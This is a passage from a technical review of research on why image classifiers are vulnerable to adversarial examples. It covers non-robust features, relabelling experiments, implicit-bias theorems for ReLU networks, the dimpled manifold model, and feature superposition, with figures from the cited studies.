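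Li and colleagues concluded that robust features may not be enough to make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that the new network relearned fragile features. When they used this network as a filter, the images it produced looked like those from an ordinary network. A second network can evidently find fragile patterns in images that were meant to contain only robust ones. The experiment shows that training data affect robustness, but not that anyone has cleanly separated the two kinds of feature.

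### Correct answers from wrong labels

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image, by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network would assign it to a chosen target class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with the correct labels.

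The new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly when the target classes were random, and 43.7% when the target was always the next class in the list, so that every dog had the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine animal groups, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, but these are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes involved are dog breeds.

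The result is surprising because nearly all of the training labels look wrong to a person. In the version with shifted labels, every image is labeled as the class after the one it visibly shows. A network that relied on the shapes of dogs would therefore learn to give dogs the next class's label, and it would fail on clean images. But the new network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the test images, far fewer than it classified correctly. It had learned more about the classes from the small perturbations than from the visible animals and vehicles.

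At least some adversarial perturbations therefore contain patterns that help classify clean images. Meaningless noise that exploited the quirks of one network would not have helped a second network do this. The patterns are not just accidents of the training set, because they helped with images that neither network had seen. The new networks also scored 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted ones on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately.

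When the researchers perturbed the images with a robust network instead, accuracy dropped to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. In the shifted case, the new network gave 65.5% of the test images the shifted label, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible content. Models trained on the same data may learn the same fragile patterns, which could also explain why an adversarial example made to fool one model can fool another.

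### Leaks, errors and bugs

The online journal Distill published several responses to the paper in 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh pointed out that the attack may also add faint traces of robust features, such as a little of the target class's usual colour. A network could learn from these without using any fragile pattern. Goh found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. This objection is weaker for the version with shifted targets, because the original image's much stronger robust features point to the wrong answer.

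In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and it too generalised to the correctly labelled test set. Wallace described the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors, in which training on one model's mistakes transfers what that model learned to a second model. This makes the result less mysterious, but the perturbations must still be informative. Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels at random or by a fixed rule, so what the first network had learned could reach the second only through the changed pixels.

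In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) posed the most direct challenge by building adversarial examples that carry no useful features. The attack uses the target network and ten others of the same design, each trained from a different random start. Like any targeted attack, it lowers the target network's loss for the wrong label. It also lowers the other networks' average loss for the correct label, which steers the search away from any pattern they recognise. The attack fooled the target network on 98.6% of images at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A newly trained network gave the attacker's chosen label to only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

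Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with each target again the next class in the list. A network trained on the new examples classified 2.5% of clean images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. With ordinary PGD examples, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. So in this replication, visible content had more influence than the fragile patterns even with the usual attack. The reverse was true in the original experiment, which used a small L2 budget. The general finding still holds, because 23.7% is well above chance, but which kind of feature has more influence depends on the attack.

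Nakkiran also described a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 could then fool it on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it learned the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin found something similar with noise images and a linear model, and Nakkiran's result confirms that overfitting can cause fragility in a deep network.

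Another objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that agrees with it on all real data but changes sharply very close to each example. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits some artificial features. They answer that such features would not have let networks trained on the relabelled data generalise, so the experiments support a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

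In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas et al. said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argued that fixing a model's bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples while the model still relies on fragile patterns. They also noted that the examples that failed to transfer between models were the same ones that failed as training data, which fits their account of transfer.

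Since both kinds of example exist, Crawford and colleagues measured how often an ordinary attack produces each. They showed each successful adversarial example to four other networks with the same design and training. If the other networks' outputs changed about as much as they do between clean images of the two classes, the attack had used a shared feature. If their outputs changed by less than a tenth of that amount, the example can be counted as a bug in the attacked network.

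For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual limit. The smallest perturbations mostly exploit quirks, while nearly all attacks at 8/255 use patterns that other networks also respond to. Bugs were also much less stable. About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples, made with a budget of 16/255, kept the attacker's label after the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, compared with 3.9% of examples built by Nakkiran's method.

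The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It left the average L∞ perturbation needed to change a shared feature at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

This measurement assumes that a pattern recognised by five similar networks is a property of the data. The networks might also recognise the same pattern because they share a design and a training method.

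### Other training methods and other images

Li and colleagues tested whether the fragile patterns help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on filtered images in three ways: contrastive learning, where a network learns to match altered copies of the same image; masked-image modelling, where it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, where it removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images.

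The lowest ratio for any method, including ordinary supervised training, was 0.791 with CIFAR-10 images filtered through a robust network and 0.307 with images filtered through an ordinary network. In the reverse test, fragile patterns taken from a contrastive network supported 60% accuracy under contrastive learning but only about 19% under supervised training. Li and colleagues concluded that such patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features.

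Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "real" pattern. Ilyas and colleagues required only that a feature correlate with the label, and a pattern can do that without helping a network fill in a hidden patch of an image. But if the patterns were in the images for any learner to use, they should carry over better than they do. The fragile patterns a network learns evidently depend on its training objective as well as on the data.

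Within supervised training, the relabelling result has been reproduced on very different images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five collections of medical images, each image shrunk to 32 pixels a side. Networks trained only on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. On tissue slides, they reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The targets were random, so Goh's objection about leaked robust features applies too.

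In the same study, an ordinary network scored 88.55% on unaltered tissue slides, and an adversarially trained one scored 76.08%. On test images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network dropped to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. Fragile patterns seem to help when new images closely resemble the training images and to hurt when they don't.

Fragile patterns may mislead a network even on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. When the researchers removed the fine detail from the photographs in the smaller group, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. However, any two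 networks make some different mistakes, and the researchers had selected these photographs because the ordinary network got them wrong, so any alteration could only raise its score.

In a more informative test, the researchers combined the fine detail of a misclassified photograph with the coarse structure of one that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network repeated the original mistake on only 0.17% of these hybrids. In these photographs, at least, the effect of the fine detail depends on the image around it.

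### Whether people respond to the same patterns

If adversarial perturbations contain real information about a class, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by asking 38 people to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut short further processing. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input as the human eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of its 255 levels, four times the usual limit in attacks on networks.

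People made more mistakes on these pictures than on the same pictures with the perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the image. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the aligned version. In another test, neither answer was correct. For instance, a picture of an aeroplane might carry a perturbation towards "dog". In all three pairs, people chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

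*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives effect sizes for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The aligned perturbation raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Some of the increase may come from the perturbation hiding important details. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people still made errors on 13.5% of the aligned pictures and 8.9% of the others.

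The researchers therefore ran further experiments with smaller perturbations and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class. In the most careful experiment, with 389 participants, the photograph belonged to neither of two classes, and the researchers perturbed one copy towards each. For example, participants might see two pictures of an omelette and choose which looked more like a cat. The researchers used the same pair to ask about both classes, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could not explain the result.

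People gave the answer the attack was designed to produce about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance, averaged over perturbations of 2 to 16 levels. With changes of 2 levels, they did so on 52% of trials. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

Other experiments have used more conspicuous images, including patterns that look like television static. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial cues. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for which images and answer options were used.

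Guesses of that kind are harder in the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, where both pictures come from the same photograph. But people may still respond to different parts of a perturbation than networks do. In a direct comparison, participants preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks to those made with convolutional networks. Self-attention networks compare distant parts of an image, while convolutional networks build up from small neighbourhoods. The preferred perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to choose the picture in each pair with more edges. Some of the shared sensitivity may therefore come from faint but visible outlines rather than the noise-like patterns that the relabelled networks learned.

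## The view that gradient descent picks fragile solutions

Many different networks can fit the same training set, and gradient descent reaches some of them far more readily than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because it isn't written into the loss function. Theorists first studied it as a possible reason why very large networks still do well on new data. Several groups have since proved that, on some simple kinds of data, it leads to boundaries close to the data, even though equally accurate networks with distant boundaries exist. In those cases, neither the data nor the network's design forces the classifier to be fragile.

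### Which solution training approaches

Gradient descent's bias is known exactly for logistic regression on data that a flat boundary can separate. The loss keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights approaches the one whose boundary is farthest, in L2 distance, from the nearest training example. The bias therefore favours robustness in a linear model.

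The effect can take many steps to appear. In the worked example that started from weights of (−0.5, 1), the boundary was 1 away from the input (2, 1) after one step, while the largest possible distance is 2.24. Every later step adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the weights, so the starting weights matter less over time, but each step is smaller than the last. The distance reaches 2.0 after about 60 steps and 2.17 after about 9,000.

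Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many neural networks, under three main conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases meet this condition, and a two-layer network may keep the biases in its first layer.
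- The loss shrinks exponentially as the score moves further to the correct side. Cross-entropy does this.
- The network has reached a point in training where it classifies every training example correctly.

From then on, the loss falls towards zero and the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙ f(xₙ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example n

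Here f is the network's score and yₙ is +1 or −1. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. This is equivalent to maximising the margin in weight space, which is the smallest such score divided by ‖θ‖^L. A stationary point (or KKT point) meets the first-order conditions that any optimal solution must meet. In a linear model such a point is optimal, but in a deeper network it may not be.

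For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version for ordinary steps requires a smoother activation function. Real training also stops long before the limit. In a test on MNIST, the weight-space margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data.

Lyu and Li expected a larger weight-space margin to help against attacks. In a fully connected ReLU network, the distance from a training example to the boundary is at least as large as this margin, and in their experiments longer training made networks noticeably more robust. But the margin is only a lower limit on the distance, so a network with a larger margin may still have a closer boundary.

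### Two networks that fit the same data

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example of gradient descent picking a fragile solution. The d training inputs have length √d and lie along different axes of a d-dimensional space, so they are perpendicular to one another. Half are labelled positive and half negative. The example compares two networks, each with one ReLU neuron per training input. Each neuron's weights point towards its input, and the network adds the neuron's output if that input's label is positive and subtracts it if the label is negative.

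Each neuron in the first network has a bias of −1, which keeps it well below its threshold on every input except its own. The second network has no biases and needs only half the weight on each input coordinate. The two networks compare as follows for d = 3,072.

| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Score of every training input, on its correct side | 1 | 1 |
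| What each other neuron receives, before the ReLU | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | about 6,150 | about 3,070 |
| L2 change that flips an answer | at least 27.7 | 2.83 is enough |

The second network has the larger weight-space margin because it produces the same scores with smaller weights. But all of its other neurons sit exactly at their thresholds, so even a tiny push in the right direction switches them on. To flip a positive input, an attacker adds a small amount of every negative input. The 1,536 negative neurons then each contribute a little, together subtracting 2 from a score of 1. In the first network, a push that small leaves those neurons off. The biases that keep them off count towards the size of the weights, so maximising the weight-space margin favours smaller biases.

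Vardi and colleagues then proved that training itself leads to fragile networks on data of this kind. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fixed share of each label. The number of inputs m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. For exactly perpendicular inputs and d = 3,072, the limit is 1,024 inputs.

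Under these conditions, some network fits the data and changes its answers only after a perturbation of length proportional to √d. Yet at every stationary point of the margin problem, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) flips the network's answer on every training input. The attacker multiplies each training input by its label, adds up the results, and shifts each input forward or backward along this sum, depending on the input's label. The result doesn't depend on the network's width or its starting weights.

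Experiments suggest that the limit on m is stricter than it needs to be. The researchers trained networks on random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 in the largest case). At least 92% of the examples ended up at or near the smallest score, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of them. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But to get close to the theoretical limit of training, the researchers had to keep raising the step size until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in normal practice.

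### Good answers on new data, close boundaries

The theorem applies only to the training inputs and doesn't address accuracy on other inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) deals with both gaps by replacing single points with clusters. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each input is a centre plus normally distributed noise. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster, and may be much larger than d.

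On such data, every two-layer ReLU network at a stationary point of the margin problem classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however many neurons it has. If both labels cover a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes nearly all of those classifications. A network with one neuron per cluster, and biases that keep every neuron off except the one for the input's cluster, is just as accurate and withstands perturbations proportional to √d. Copying the label of the nearest training example also withstands perturbations of that size when the clusters are tight. The fragile networks generalise well here, so overfitting is not the cause of their fragility.

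The conditions are strict at realistic sizes. With 3,072 inputs, perpendicular centres and clusters with a radius of about 1, they allow at most nine clusters.

A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Take k exactly perpendicular centres μ₁, …, μ_k, each of length √d, with labels y₁, …, y_k equal to +1 or −1. Suppose the score is w·x, with

w = (y₁μ₁ + … + y_kμ_k)/d

At any centre, every term but its own is zero, so the score is exactly the label and the classifier is right. The length of w is √(kd)/d, or √(k/d). The distance from a centre to the boundary is the size of the score divided by that length:

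1/√(k/d) = √(d/k)

With d = 3,072 and k = 100, the boundary is 5.5 away. Two centres are √(2d), or 78, apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 39 away.

For a positive cluster, the shortest successful perturbation subtracts 1% of every positive centre and adds 1% of every negative one. Each of these hundred changes lowers the score by 0.01, which brings it from 1 to 0. The input still contains 99% of its own centre and at most 1% of any other. Small changes add up in a similar way in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, but over pixels rather than clusters.

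### Neurons that learn an average

A ReLU network doesn't have to sum all the centres in this way, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent can lead it to. They analysed a two-layer network trained on perpendicular clusters for a finite number of steps, not just in the limit. The weights of every neuron that adds to the score approach a multiple of the sum of all the positive centres, and the weights of every neuron that subtracts from it approach the same multiple of the sum of the negative ones. The network then behaves as if it had two neurons, however many it has. It classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but perturbations of size proportional to √(d/k) reduce its accuracy nearly to zero.

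This proof requires very small starting weights, a fixed second layer and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. With ten clusters, k¹⁰ is ten billion. But averaging also occurred in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, so the number of dimensions actually needed is probably much lower.

They also looked for averaging in image features. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small ReLU network on features from an existing image classifier. When they labelled the training images only by group, each set of weights pointed about equally towards all five classes in its group. When they labelled the images by class, each set pointed mainly towards one class.

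Li, Pan and colleagues proved that, on the artificial data, training finds a robust network if the labels name each example's cluster. Each neuron then learns a single cluster centre, and the two-class answer computed from the cluster probabilities withstands perturbations proportional to √d. A fragile network can also fit these labels perfectly, but implicit bias leads training to the robust one.

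In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, deep networks trained on ten classes also withstood attacks on a two-class task better than networks trained on the two classes directly. But more detailed labels don't solve the problem, since ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 networks are still easy to fool. Each class may itself contain many clusters that the network averages, but these experiments don't test that.

### The same bias with a different activation

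*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) keeps the two labels but changes the activation function. For an input of length 1, each neuron multiplies the usual ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. Setting p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU neuron, while with p = 3 an input at a wide angle to the weights has little effect.

The change matters early in training. If the starting weights are very small, the neurons' weight vectors first change direction while staying short, and grow only later. A neuron that adds to the score turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it, with negative-class inputs subtracted. With p = 1, all of these inputs have equal weight, so the neuron turns towards the average of the positive centres. With p = 3, the input closest in angle has the most weight, and the neuron tends to align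 with a single centre.

Min and Vidal calculated how large an attack exact versions of the two resulting classifiers can each withstand. In the example with 3,072 dimensions and 100 clusters, the limit is 5.5 for the averaging classifier and 39, or half the distance to another cluster, for the one that learned each centre.

They conjectured that training reaches these classifiers, but their theorem covers only the early turning phase, on a dataset made up of the exact centres. Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with the conjecture. Li, Pan and colleagues later proved the part about ordinary ReLU networks in a slightly different setting. The other part may also have a proof by now, since *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper titled *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*, and orthonormal GMMs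 are this kind of clustered data.

Min and Vidal tested the new activation on real images by training two-layer networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, a task in which each digit forms a natural cluster. Robustness to L∞ attacks rose with p, and accuracy on clean digits rose slightly. Contrary to the theory, the neurons did not learn individual digits, but their outputs were more varied than in an ordinary ReLU network. The researchers suspect that this variety explains the improvement.

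Whether implicit bias harms robustness therefore depends on the activation function, the labels and the loss. For example, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes how gradient descent, in logistic regression with adversarial training, approaches a direction with a large margin against perturbed inputs. The proofs that implicit bias causes fragility apply to two-layer networks, data in nearly perpendicular clusters, and L2 perturbations. Nobody has shown that photographs form such clusters in pixel space, where two pictures of the same object can be very far apart.

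### Directions the data never vary in

The perturbations in these theorems are combinations of training inputs or cluster centres, but training can also leave a network fragile in directions that no training input contains. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data confined to a flat subspace of the input space, like dots on a sheet of paper in a room. Real images come close to this. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance.

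Each step of gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs. If no input has any component in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. In the worked example with starting weights (−0.5, 1), part of the starting weights remained after training for this reason. The resulting boundary is tilted like the one Tanay and Griffin described, but the tilt comes from the starting weights rather than overfitting.

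With standard starting weights, the gradient of the score in the unused directions is almost certain to have a length of at least

√(½ × share of neurons active × share of directions unused)

If half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, the score can change by 0.47 per unit of distance. At this rate, a score of 2 would fall to zero within a distance of about 4. That is small compared with the length of the input, which is about 55 for 3,072 numbers of size around 1.

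A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient may shrink as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single direction, perpendicular to all the data, can flip the answer for any input, given enough active neurons of the right sign. But this second proof applies only when there are far more unused directions than neurons. For CIFAR-10-sized images, it would cover only networks with fewer than ten neurons. The researchers consider this a limitation of their proof technique.

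Their explanation suggests that smaller starting weights would help, as would L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, including those the data never affect. They tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions of variation. This made the network harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks that had to stay off the data subspace, but attacks confined to the subspace worked about as well as before. Neither remedy would help against averaging, which doesn't depend on leftover weights.

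### The dimpled manifold

Many researchers think that natural images lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training places the boundary in two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the whole surface and stays there. In the second, it develops shallow dimples that put it on the correct side of each training example, such as just below cat images and just above images of the other class.

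On this view, the decision boundary lies almost flat along the surface formed by the data, rather than standing between the classes like a wall. A steep gradient perpendicular to this surface lets shallow dimples in the boundary separate neighbouring examples. This makes training easier, but it also means that a short step off the surface changes the answer. Such a step need not resemble the other class. It looks like noise because it consists of small changes spread over thousands of pixels.

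Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in networks with two or three inputs. In a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. However, the distance was already small before training began.

They also ran PGD in three versions: unrestricted, confined to the surface, and confined to directions perpendicular to it. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The table gives each version's average L2 distance to an adversarial example, as a multiple of the unrestricted attack's distance. The last column gives the multiple that *Robustness of classifiers* predicts for an attack limited to the same number of random directions.

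| Images | Dimensions of surface and of image | Attack off the surface | Attack on the surface | Prediction for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The results support the model less strongly than they first appear to. An attack that has to stay off the surface works almost as well as an unrestricted one, but most directions in pixel space lead off the surface, so most perturbations do too, whatever the boundary looks like. An attack confined to the surface needs larger perturbations, but one confined to equally few random directions would be expected to need a similar increase. Only on CIFAR-10 did the surface make attacks harder than that.

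The estimate of the surface was also rough. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the unrestricted attack moved images by only 0.30. The estimate still captured some real structure, since perturbations along the surface made visual sense, such as painting the grass around an aeroplane blue to turn it into a ship.

The model can also explain the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues in another way. An adversarial image of a cat lies just across the first network's boundary, on the side that matches its new label. A second network trained on many such images can fit them with a boundary nearly the same as the first network's, and that boundary classifies clean images correctly.

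Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as compatible and match non-robust features with directions off the surface. This match can't be strictly correct, because a non-robust feature has to help predict the labels of clean images, and a direction in which clean images never vary can't do that. The accounts can overlap only in directions where clean images vary slightly and that variation is related to the class.

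## The view that crowded internal features interfere

The explanations so far treat the decision boundary as a surface in the space of inputs. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of a network compute, have proposed that classifiers can also be fooled because of how they represent features. A hidden layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine hundreds of these small effects to change the classifier's answer.

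### Overlapping directions

The outputs of a hidden layer's neurons form a vector h, known as the layer's activations. Many interpretability researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of these vectors, and that h is a weighted sum of the directions:

h = a₁v₁ + … + a_M v_M

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, with a length of 1, and a_i is how strongly the input activates that feature. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with v_j, which gives

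v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference that every other active feature adds to the readout, in proportion to its overlap with v_j.

A layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some of them must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is common at the output of a network. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers.

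Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. A photograph of a kitchen activates no features for giraffes or sails, so most terms in the sum are zero. A later layer can remove the little interference that remains by subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero, as a ReLU neuron with a negative bias does. Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that compressed sensing theory guarantees that this kind of recovery usually succeeds on random inputs. The guarantee does not cover inputs that someone has chosen to make recovery fail.

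Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary input activates three of them at strength 1, which adds 0.3 to the target's readout, and a bias of −0.4 cancels it. An attacker nudges all 400 features by 0.025. Each nudge adds 0.0025 to the readout, so together they add 1.0, far more than the bias can cancel. The whole change has a length of 0.025 × √400, or 0.5. A change of the same length to the target feature alone would have raised its readout by 0.5, and nudges in random directions would typically have shifted it by about 0.05.

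The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels. Superposition adds the prediction that the attack should push features that overlap the target but are otherwise unrelated to it. That could explain why perturbations look like noise.

The advantage from crowding in a single layer is modest, though. An overlap of 0.1 is about the smallest typical overlap that 401 directions can have in 80 dimensions, or five features per dimension. When N directions spread out as evenly as possible over d dimensions, the best perturbation moves a readout √(N/d) times as far as it would without overlap. Five features per dimension give a factor of 2.2, and a factor of 10 would take a hundred. Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect compounds, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. (These lengths also assume that the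 attacker can set each feature directly. On a real image, every nudge has to come from changes to the pixels.)

### Toy models with adjustable crowding

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the idea in a small network whose features are known. Its input is 100 numbers, each representing one feature. The network is trained to compress them into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100 through a ReLU layer. If the features are rarely zero, the network represents only some of them. If they are more often zero, it packs more of them into the 20 units, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often the features were zero.

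Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, with the share of active features ranging from 100% down to 10%. They then attacked each network with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input, chosen to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In that arrangement each feature overlaps only its partner, so an attacker has little interference to combine, but Gorton and Lewis regard the dip as unexplained.

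Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, which might affect the comparison. The reverse experiment avoids this problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and training networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. Adversarial training lowered both the networks' vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much, on average, as those in the robust one. The robust networks also tended to withstand attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

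Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied which features adversarial training removes from this toy model. At four sparsity levels, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinarily trained networks did (their weights for those features shrank almost to zero). Elimadi then built data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 faint ones, multiplied by 0.2, to imitate the robust and non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

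This connects two explanations that can seem to conflict. A network that relies on fragile patterns has more features to store, so its layers are more crowded. Giving up those patterns leaves room to spread out the rest. But the experiment's design made this result very likely. The attack budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input length, while a faint feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore completely overwhelm any faint feature, and leaving one out added about 1/900 as much error as leaving out a strong one. The toy model also reconstructs its input and has no labels, so its faint features can't be useful for classification in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues meant. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and suggests testing the idea on real networks.

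### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in one. They could only compare versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different L2 budgets. They estimated superposition using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, picked from a much longer list. Crowded features should be harder to rebuild.

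The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, given the same number of directions per input. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Robust networks may instead keep less information about the image. Their activations might then vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the remaining features overlapped less.

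They also counted the autoencoder features that each image activated. In the last of the network's four stages, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images perturbed by PGD. In earlier stages, PGD raised the count by 10% to 40%. The single-step fast gradient sign method barely raised it in the last stage. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that changes many features at once, but it doesn't show that those features overlap, because a perturbation could also activate hundreds of perpendicular features.

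### Attacks on a crowded classifier

A network that assigns classes makes it easier to test whether interference moves a decision boundary. Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which the correct class is known even after an attack. The input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m hidden dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and computes one logit per class from them.

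Such a network can go wrong when, for example, it represents four classes, with one evidence number each, in two hidden dimensions. Evidence for class A points east, B north, C west and D south, and the network reads each class's score along that class's direction. Evidence for C then cancels evidence for A, and evidence for D cancels evidence for B, because they point in opposite directions.

| | A | B | C | D |
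|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Logit before the attack | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
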